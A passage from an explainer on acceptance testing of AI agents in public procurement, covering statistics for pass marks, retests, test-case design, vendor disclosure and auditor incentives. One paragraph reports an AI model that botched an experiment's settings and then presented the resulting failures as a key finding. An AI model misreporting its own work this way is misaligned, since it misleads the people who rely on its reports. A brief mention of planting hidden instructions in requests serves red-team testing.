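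The agency's 200 cases are too few for this purpose. Even if the agent never pays the wrong person in any of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about 90 misdirected payments in a backlog of 6,000 requests.

The vendor also faces a risk, because an agent that makes the error once in 1,000 runs will fail a 300-run, zero-failure test 26% of the time. To keep that risk to 5%, the vendor needs an agent that makes the error about once in 6,000 runs.

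A few hard cases can provide stronger evidence than many ordinary ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on 520 ordinary prompts barely helps to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. In Kaur's illustration, if an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts. For the refund agent, the tester might hide instructions in a request or invent two customers with nearly identical names. The results would not measure the error rate on ordinary requests, so the agency should report them separately.

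All this applies to failures that somebody thought to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They build on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 test requests produced five kinds of failure that appeared only once, there is roughly a 0.5% chance that the next request will produce a new kind. Testers can check the upper limit after every run and stop once it is low enough.

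### Repeated runs and near-copies

The binomial formula treats the 200 results as independent. Running 40 cases five times each also produces 200 results and takes much less work than writing 200 cases, but it gives less information about the agent's work as a whole.

Suppose the agent either always passes or always fails each case. Five runs of a case then give the agency no more information than one run. To score 190 out of 200, the agent has to pass 38 of the 40 cases. An agent with a true success rate of 90% does that 22% of the time, compared with 0.8% for 200 separate cases. The buyer's risk is therefore more than 25 times as high with the same pass mark.

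Agents aren't usually that consistent, so the real effect is smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, into two parts:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of runs of each. B measures how much the true success rate varies between cases, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only W/K, whereas more cases reduce the whole variance. In Miller's example, where the questions' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running every question a second time reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

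Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks can make a score look much more precise than it is. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points.

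The same problem arises when cases are nearly copies of each other. A vendor or agency can easily turn 40 situations into 200 cases by changing the names and amounts. Statisticians call such groups of related cases clusters. Miller, who works at Anthropic, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was about three times as large when it accounted for the clusters. A contract should therefore state how many distinct situations the suite contains as well as how many cases.

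Repeated runs are still useful because nobody can calculate pass^k without them, and a single run can be lucky. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent setups ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. An unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though some of the setups used the model's least random setting. Those agents solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, and scores near 95% should vary less. But if the refund agent has a 95% chance of passing each case, its score will typically move by about three cases from one run to the next, which is enough to turn a 192 into a 189.

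The value of repeated runs depends on what the agency wants to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. With enough repeated runs, the agency can measure accuracy on the 200 cases almost perfectly. But it is paying for accuracy on the requests that come in afterward, and measuring that takes more cases.

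### What retests do

An agent with a true success rate of 93% passes the refund test about one time in six. If the contract lets the vendor retest the unchanged agent on 200 new cases, the chance of at least one pass rises to 30% after two attempts and 60% after five. With unlimited retests, almost any agent will eventually pass.

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that some drug manufacturers retested failed samples until one passed and then ignored the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It tells manufacturers to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in light of the results. A retest can replace the original result if the laboratory clearly made an error. Otherwise the manufacturer has to report and consider every result, passing or failing.

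A software contract can borrow most of this. Unless something went wrong with the test itself, a failure should count for something.

A cap on attempts is the simplest remedy, but even two attempts nearly double the chance that the 93% agent passes. The parties can also pool the results, so that an agent that fails the first test has to reach 380 out of 400 across both. Or they can raise the pass mark on every attempt to allow for the number of tries. The table compares these rules for a poor agent and a good one, using new cases each time:

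| Rule | Agent at 93% passes | Agent at 97% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test, pass mark 190 | 16.6% | 96.0% |
| Up to two tests, pass mark 190 | 30.5% | 99.8% |
| Up to five tests, pass mark 190 | 59.7% | over 99.9% |
| One test, then a second with pooled results | 18.5% | 99.4% |
| Up to five tests, pass mark 193 | 13.0% | 99.9% |

Pooling looks very attractive because it gives the good agent nearly all the benefit of a second chance while barely helping the poor one. It is a form of double sampling, in which a factory takes a planned second sample when the first is inconclusive. Lecture notes from the University of Rhode Island describe how factories extend this to several samples, or inspect one item at a time and decide after each whether to accept, reject or continue.

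Unlike a batch of pills, however, an agent may improve between tests. After a cure period, the vendor will argue, perhaps rightly, that the old failures came from a version it has since fixed. Pooling the results seems fair when the vendor has changed little or nothing, but after a substantial fix, a new test with a stricter mark makes more sense. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses a related correction from clinical trials, Pocock's method, which spreads the permitted error over all the planned looks at the data. The right mark depends on the maximum number of attempts, which is another reason to write that number into the contract.

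A higher score after the cure period is weak evidence that the fix worked. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small agents that repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept any edit that raised their score on 40 questions. In the experiments that included one real improvement, 30% to 42% of the edits they kept did not improve accuracy on a larger set of new questions. The method proposed in *PACE* instead runs the old and new versions on the same questions and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. At its standard settings, it accepts a new version after eight such questions if the new version wins them all. The agency could compare the versions before and after a fix in the same way.

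Stopping a test early has the same effect as a hidden retest. A vendor that can watch the running score and end the test whenever the score is above 95% gets a chance to pass after every case. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated this with game-playing agents of equal skill. A tester who checked an ordinary 95% interval continuously, and stopped at the first favorable result, found a difference in 61% of 2,000 trials. The contract should require all 200 cases to run unless the parties have agreed on a stopping rule designed for repeated checks.

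### When the cases don't match the work

Every calculation so far assumes that the test cases resemble the requests the agent will receive. If they don't, adding more cases only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent performs on the wrong kind of request.

Suppose the refund agent handles 98% of ordinary requests correctly but only 60% of those involving closed bank accounts. Only four of the suite's 200 cases involve closed accounts, but 15% of real requests do. The agent's expected score on the suite is about 97%, and the agent will pass more than 95% of the time, but it will handle only about 92% of real requests correctly. With 2,000 cases in the same mix, it would be almost certain to pass. As Milletarì and Kundu note, running the cases more often doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix either.

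If the agency knows the real proportions, it can weight the results so that closed accounts count for 15% of the score. Li and colleagues similarly extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way. But with only four closed-account cases, each one would move the weighted score by almost four percentage points, so the agency would need to add many more to make the score reliable.

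## Tests written by the buyer

The most practical reason for an agency to write the tests itself is that only the agency has the real requests they are meant to match. It can count how many involve closed accounts, how many arrive in Spanish and how many come from people who are mistaken. A vendor would have to guess these numbers or ask the agency for them.

The buyer also has a stronger incentive to include the awkward cases that a vendor would rather leave out. If a poor agent passes, the vendor still collects its fee, while the agency has to answer the complaints and try to recover the misdirected money.

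But an official's interests can differ from the agency's. The official who championed the project may have promised results by the end of the fiscal year, and may prefer a pass in September to finding a problem with closed accounts. The agency can also benefit from failing an agent that deserves to pass. If a cheaper agent comes on the market after the agency signs, a suite that only the agency controls gives it an easy way out of the contract. To help with both problems, the agency should settle the cases and grading rules before it sees any scores, and someone other than the project's sponsor should approve them.

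### Testing duties of US federal agencies

If the refund agency is part of the US federal government, it must do some of its own testing. The main rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that officials usually call M-25-22. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts if the agency exercises an option to renew them after that date. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, components of national security systems, or common commercial products, such as word processors, that merely include some AI.

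The duties vary a lot in strength:

| Stage | What the agency does | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market research | Seeks demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including those of its own network | Should, where practicable |
| Comparing proposals | Tests the proposed products to learn what they can and can't do | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Comparing proposals | Considers building a test environment on its own network | Should |
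| Writing the contract | Secures the ability to monitor and evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter | Must |
| Independent evaluation | Uses data that the agency has defined | Must |
| Independent evaluation | Keeps that data from the vendor, and makes it as similar as possible to the data in real use | Should |
| Testing by the vendor | Monitors it closely and requires results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce | Must, with verification or reproduction "if practicable" |

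The vendor must give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead "when most appropriate", but the memorandum doesn't define when that is. The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it can't stop the agency from disclosing those procedures or the results internally. A vendor could still try to stop the agency from sharing them outside the agency.

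Agencies "should" keep the test data from the vendor, but they don't have to. They must use agency-defined data when they conduct an independent evaluation. The contract must make such evaluations possible, but the agency decides how often to hold one. Agencies must also test before award, although *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), has a summary table that lists this among the things they are "encouraged" to do.

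None of these duties makes acceptance depend on a score. An agency could test an agent before award, write quarterly evaluations into the contract, and still accept a delivered agent that did badly. If the agency wants the right to refuse an agent that scores 189, it has to put that right in the contract.

Test cases are harder to keep secret when the vendor hosts the agent. The refund agent runs on the vendor's servers, which receive every test request the first time the agency uses it. OMB requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. Test requests would presumably count as such data, but the ban doesn't stop one of the vendor's engineers from reading them in a log. The agency can run the agent on its own network if the vendor allows it. Otherwise it should assume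 that the vendor knows a case once the agency has run it.

### Public benchmarks as a substitute

Writing a suite is a lot of work and hundreds of agent benchmarks already exist, so a buyer might reasonably ask why it can't just choose one of those and set a pass mark.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that a public body could rely on, using criteria drawn from research on public administration. By these criteria, a benchmark should divide the work into meaningful tasks and connect them as a real process does, so that an early mistake affects later steps. Each task should be realistic, and the mix of tasks should be too. The tasks should come from the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The benchmark should report how often the agent succeeds, what it costs to run and how fairly it treats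 different groups.

The researchers used an AI model to check about 1,300 papers against these criteria, and no benchmark met them all. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Only eight benchmarks were both organized around a process and specific to the public sector. These covered subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics, so they would not be much help to an office that refunds permit fees.

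The counts are rough, because the model's labels did not always match those of the researchers, who labeled 54 papers by hand. The model labeled benchmarks as following a process far too often, in 27% of these papers against the researchers' 9%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this overcounting makes their negative finding safer. They are only partly right, because the model labeled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did (15% against 24%) and may have missed some suitable benchmarks. However, the main finding depends mostly on how few papers report both cost and fairness, and the model and the researchers agreed well on those two criteria.

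One could also object that the criteria are too demanding. A benchmark of retail refunds would fail the public-sector criterion but could still be informative, as the researchers accept for general office tasks, and could help the agency decide which vendors to invite. But it would test agents on a shop's refund policy rather than the agency's rules, and an agent can be good at applying one and bad at applying the other.

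The two neglected measurements, cost and fairness, are worth including in a buyer's own suite. Cost is easy to record on every run, but fairness takes more planning. Rystrøm and colleagues mention a benchmark called MAPS that compares agents' performance across 11 languages, and the refund agency could similarly compare requests in English and Spanish. But if only 20 of the 200 cases are in Spanish and the agent passes 18 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate in Spanish runs from 70% to 97%. That is too wide to be of much use, so the agency would need a separate, larger set of Spanish requests.

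Broader benchmarks have a different problem, since the best model overall may not be the best at the buyer's work. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. They left out government to concentrate on fields where the most advanced models matter most. That is a sensible choice for tracking AI progress, but it makes the ranking of little use to a permit office.

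The research group Epoch AI found a similar reversal with the previous versions of two leading models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

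Epoch AI has also tested models as an employer would. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly at work, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. In October 2026, the group tried this on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

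In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described tasks that each had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They called this a failing grade because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

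In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit, which caps how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have passed this work, but a researcher who plans such experiments would see the mistake.

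In November Epoch tested newer versions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but when analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

Two models with similar index scores did equally well on Epoch's own work in October, but their successors, also with similar index scores, were 17 points apart in November, a difference the index didn't show. The 17-point gap is uncertain because a test like this has few tasks. The October round had 11, so a model that improves from 20% to 80% on just one of them raises its average by more than five points. Epoch also wrote the rubrics and did the grading, so the result reflects one employer's taste, but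 a buyer writing its own test would want it to reflect the buyer's taste.

The gap would help a buyer choose between the two models, but it wouldn't justify accepting either. If Epoch had made the employee standard its acceptance criterion, both would have failed. A buyer needs to know how many jobs are good enough to use, and the average share of rubric items met doesn't show that. An agent that meets 82% of the items on every task may produce nothing usable, while one that completes 82% of tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely could be very useful.

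The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as architectural drawings and web apps, counts usable jobs directly. Human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Those projects are much harder than a permit refund, but the number of jobs a client would accept is the right thing to measure in a contract.

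Buyers have to keep easy cases in an acceptance suite, even though Epoch dropped one from its test. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes sense for tracking progress, because researchers learn little about the next model from a task that a model nearly always passes. But if 70% of refund requests are routine, a useful agent would score very poorly on an acceptance suite without them.

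### From old requests to test cases

Most buyers have never written a benchmark, but they have years of completed work. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning such work into tests. It contains 94 tasks, built with seven companies in fields including recruitment, procurement and healthcare. The tasks start from the jobs that the companies need an agent to do, whereas many benchmarks start from whatever finished work is easy to grade.

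The method has four stages. The first is choosing the partners, which for a single buyer means choosing which part of its work to test.

The second stage, finding out what the work involves, took about a month per company, with at least weekly meetings. People often describe their own jobs badly. A company that handles clinical trial data first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured data format. It became clear in the meetings that someone doing this had to identify the phases of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields on a form and check the result against other constraints. Similarly, refund clerks might say that they "check whether the person paid twice" and forget to mention that they also check whether the bank has already reversed one of the payments. A suite based on the first description will test a much easier job.

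At this stage the parties also decide which part of a long process can be tested on its own and where the right answers will come from. Lu and colleagues took answers from real business decisions where they could.

In the third stage, each task becomes a standard package containing the request, settings such as the time limit, the input files, and a grading program with any reference answers. The researchers designed the package and the companies filled it in. This division of labor would suit a public agency, because clerks can supply requests and correct outcomes without knowing how to write a grading program.

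The last stage is to run current agents on the tasks and fix any problems with the tasks. Each company needed three or four rounds. A buyer should plan for the same, because the first version of a suite will probably contain impossible cases and cases that any agent would pass.

The best product tested scored 64 out of 100, but the tests used models from early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. As on SWE-Bench Pro, the score also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 in one agent product and 53 in another.

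Real decisions can be a poor answer key. In one AlphaEval task, the agent reads 24 résumés for an internship at a startup accelerator and picks exactly six candidates. The grader compares these picks with the candidates the accelerator chose to interview, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's picks that were right with the share of the right candidates that it found. If the accelerator also chose six people, an agent that picked at random would score 25% on average. Recruitment had the lowest scores of AlphaEval's six fields, at about 30. The agents may have been bad at judging candidates, but a second recruiter might also have chosen differently, since one of the criteria was a "passion for cutting-edge technology".

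Refund decisions follow written rules, so the problem is smaller, but clerks still make mistakes. Suppose the agency copies its answer key from old files, and 3% of the old decisions were wrong. A perfect agent would then fail about six of the 200 cases, using up six of its ten allowed failures. An agent that is right 97% of the time would match the key only about 94% of the time, and its chance of passing would drop from 96% to about 36%. Having two experienced clerks decide every case again, without seeing the old decision, costs little compared with a dispute over a failed test.

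Old files can cause other problems. The agent should see the records as they stood when the request came in, because a later version may show the refund the clerk issued, which gives away the answer. The agency has to replace names and account numbers without breaking the links between them. If the refund rules have changed, someone has to work out the right answer under the current ones. The files also leave out people who gave up on the old process, perhaps because the form was confusing. They may come back once an agent is available at midnight and answers in plain language.

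The suite should also keep vague requests like "you people took my money again" as members of the public write them. Lu and colleagues found that removing all the ambiguity from a task removes much of what makes it difficult. Only the refund rules and the list of acceptable outcomes need to be unambiguous.

Several of the companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved. This is harmless in research and reasonable for a business deciding what to buy next, but in a contract it would let the buyer raise the pass mark after seeing the vendor's work. The agency can keep a list of stricter standards for its next purchase and grade this one by the rules both parties signed.

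### Whether buyers have the skill

All this assumes that the buyer can write good tests. Many buyers have no one who has tested an AI product, and a bad test can be worse than none because people will trust the result.

The GAO report is the best evidence for this worry. The auditors interviewed officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, and at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. They also examined 13 AI purchases in detail. Officials at all five agencies reported difficulty getting access to technical experts, defining requirements and contract terms, and choosing how to test AI before and after awarding a contract.

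At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help decide benefits claims struggled to set criteria for comparing vendors because it had too little technical expertise. Officials at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, told the auditors that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet because the products vary so much. The Defense Department initially funded Maven, a program that analyzes imagery to identify possible targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

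GAO did not choose the 13 purchases to represent all federal buying, and the difficulties are those that officials chose to describe. Nobody measured whether the agencies' tests were good.

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain some of the examples. The Maven program skipped its requirements to save time. A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help draft disaster plans and used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. It then couldn't require the vendor to test the product after award. GSA got one chatbot because a vendor added it to maintenance software, though GSA had not defined a requirement for one. Even a skilled test writer would have had little opportunity to help with these purchases. An agency that wants an acceptance test has to ask for it before choosing the type of contract.

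Leaving the tests to the vendor may not solve the problem of inexperience either. For AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. They found that 63% had little confidence that updating the underlying model improved their product, and about 70% relied on developers who did the testing as a side task. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. The survey is small, but it suggests that many sellers are not much better at testing than their customers.

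Writing a good suite requires both knowledge of what a correct refund looks like and the technical skill to build a test environment, check a grader and choose a sample size. The agency already has the knowledge, which a vendor can't easily acquire. It can borrow the technical skill, and federal agencies have tried several ways of doing so.

Pooling staff is the most direct option. OMB tells agencies to bring together people from different specialties, including IT, law, privacy and program evaluation, for each AI purchase. Maven built a network of such teams, with computer scientists, testing officials and product managers. A small agency may have nobody to put on the team, and borrowing from another agency will not always work, since all five agencies told GAO that experts were hard to get. But a refund suite doesn't need a full-time data scientist. A few weeks of help with the design and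 a few days when the results come in would probably be enough.

Pilots let a buyer learn what to test before it commits much money. Maven's officials gave several vendors relatively small contracts to try out their products before making larger purchases. The refund agency could pilot the agent by having it draft a decision on each incoming request while a clerk decides the same request. The clerk shouldn't see the draft first, or the two will agree more often than they should. After 500 requests, the agency would have a list of real disagreements, and each one would suggest a type of case for the suite. The agency should write new cases of each type for the final test, since the vendor will have seen the originals.

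A pilot can also let a buyer drop a tool before spending much on it. Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. An absolute pass mark might not have revealed this. If the refund clerks already get 98% of requests right, the agency may want to know that before it agrees to accept an agent at 95%.

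Sharing suites spreads the work across many buyers. GSA runs leading models through a common set of performance tests for USAi, its platform that gives federal agencies access to several chatbots. Officials told GAO they use the results to judge whether a new version of a model is worth its often much higher price. Common tests can screen out weak models for everyone, but they don't cover any agency's own rules. A mixed approach seems better for refunds. Many offices handle duplicate payments, closed accounts and requests from the wrong person. They could share the test environment, the graders and a core of cases, and each could add cases about its own rules. The companies in AlphaEval were wary of revealing criteria that contained competitive knowledge, but permit offices have no such reason to hide their cases from each other.

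Government buyers still have weak systems for sharing contract language and lessons. OMB directed GSA to set up an online repository of contract language and other tools for buying AI, but it is open only to the federal executive branch, so state and city offices can't use it. GAO examined purchases at four agencies and found that none was systematically collecting lessons to add to the repository. It recommended that all four require this, and they agreed.

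FEMA bought an AI system to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Staff noticed that the model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these problems but did not document them. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, although it had retired the system by February 2026. Staff could have recorded what they had learned in a folder of 50 correctly labeled photographs, which the next buyer could have used as a test.

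## Results from the vendor and from outside testers

An agency that doesn't write its own suite usually has to rely on the vendor's results, which is sometimes reasonable. The vendor knows the product best. It already has a test environment and engineers who can tell a broken tool from a bad decision by the agent. Another thousand test runs cost it very little. If 50 permit offices buy roughly the same refund agent, one thorough test of the cases they share, such as duplicate payments, also costs much less than 50 separate tests. M-25-22 also lets federal agencies leave the testing to the vendor in some cases.

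But the vendor also wants to sell the product, and vendors often disclose very little about performance when public agencies ask.

### What vendors disclose

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a fact sheet created by the GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments started in 2023 and which has more than 600 public-sector organizations as members. The fact sheet contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors on subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. The researchers examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

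The vendors explained fairly well what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 fact sheets gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some of the others gave numbers that a buyer couldn't interpret. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." Another answered the question about performance by saying that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%.

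None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Public benchmarks rarely match a buyer's work, so their absence is less serious. A vendor that tested its product on private permit records could still have said how many records it used, which cities they came from and what counted as a correct answer, but most of the vendors that gave a score described the data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

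The vendors had reasons for saying so little. Anything they write to a public agency may become public under records laws, and one vendor worried that it "could get right into your competitor's hands." Another considered its methods its main advantage. Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data that company used to train it. The coalition also publishes fact sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising.

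These are good reasons for keeping some things private, such as an agent's instructions, which may well be a trade secret. But a vendor can run its agent on 200 refund requests and report the score without revealing those instructions or knowing anything about the model's training data.

The fact sheet is voluntary and public, so the study doesn't show what vendors would supply under a contract. A buyer with a contract can promise confidentiality, as far as records laws allow, and withhold payment until the results arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends making fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing state contracts. That would probably lead to fewer blank answers. But a vendor could still comply by writing "90% accuracy based on internal testing", so the contract also has to specify what a result must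 include.

### Making a vendor's result checkable

For a result that someone else can check, the agency should ask for five things:

| What the vendor provides | For the refund agent | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system under test | Exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, plus limits on time and cost | The score may otherwise belong to a different product from the one on sale |
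| The cases | Every request, with its records and acceptable outcomes | The agency can see how many cases involve closed accounts |
| The grader | The grading program, and the version and instructions of any AI model that grades | The agency can test the grader on an agent that does nothing |
| Every run made | Logs and scores from all attempts at the suite, including abandoned ones | The vendor may otherwise make five attempts and report the best |
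| The right to rerun | Access to the same agent and test environment for a fixed period | The agency can find out whether the score holds up |

Published AI results seldom come with this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each included a few basic settings needed to repeat it. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of these settings. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

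Published scores are also rarely checked. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size. Others may come from different settings, but a buyer can't tell the two apart without knowing the settings.

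An agency with all five items can check a score by regrading the saved logs or by running the agent again. Regrading should reproduce the vendor's result exactly if the grader is a program. It will reveal a faulty grader or an arithmetic mistake, but the agency has to run the agent again to detect whether the vendor left out bad runs or altered the logs.

An agency doesn't need to repeat the whole suite to detect a large exaggeration. Suppose the vendor reports a 95% success rate on a suite of 200 cases, and the agency reruns 40 of them chosen at random. If the claim is true, about two runs will fail, and there is only about a 5% chance that five or more will. If the real rate is 85%, the chance of five or more failures is 74%. The check is much weaker against a smaller exaggeration. If the real rate is 90%, that chance is only 37%, so an agency that cares about the difference between 90%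 and 95% should rerun all 200 cases.

### Who pays the tester

A buyer without the staff to make these checks can bring in an outside tester, but whether that tester is impartial depends largely on who chooses and pays it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in India.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Under the original system, factories audited by private firms chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

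The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
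- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%.

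Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This suggests that the terms on which a buyer hires a tester may matter as much as which tester it hires.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on very high readings from a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings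 within the legal limit changed little.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but this comparison wasn't randomized.

The old system required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. The 29% rate of false reporting occurred despite these safeguards. According to J-PAL, Gujarat changed its rules in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state.

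### Applying the Gujarat experiment to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and testing software is different in several ways.

Back-checks should work even better for software. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings from the same chimney. If the parties freeze the agent and its test environment, a second tester can repeat the same cases, and two honest results should differ only because the agent's behavior varies between runs. Repeating the tests is also much cheaper than sending engineers to a factory.

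Random assignment is harder to copy. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working there, and all measured a standard set of pollutants. Far fewer firms could test a refund agent well, and each would first have to learn the agency's rules. For a single contract, the agency and the vendor could agree on three acceptable testers and draw one at random.

The agency could also put pressure on a tester, as the vendor could, since it may have its own reasons to want a pass or a failure. A simple solution is for both parties to put the fee into a separate account before the test and pay the tester the same amount whatever the result. The fee has to cover all the work, because a tester that needs three weeks but is paid for one will probably test less thoroughly. The contract could also allow the parties to withhold part of the fee until a second tester has repeated 40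 of the 200 cases.

However, the experiment made auditors report more honestly on pollutants that the rules already specified. Nobody has specified what a refund agent's test should measure. A tester could run a suite with no cases involving closed accounts and truthfully report a score of 98%. Changing how the tester gets paid won't fix that, so somebody who knows the agency's work still has to choose or approve the cases.

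*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something like Gujarat's central pool for leading AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independently run fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also propose accrediting assessors and limiting how long they can work with one company.

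Their plan is for the severe risks of general-purpose AI, but a group of permit offices could adopt a smaller version. Each vendor would pay the group a fixed fee, and the group would pick the tester. Having the group, rather than the vendor, choose and pay the tester is probably the more valuable part of the plan, because auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even with certification and limits on repeat work already in place.

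### Programs and certificates in 2026

Buyers may encounter several kinds of outside assessment, which examine quite different things:

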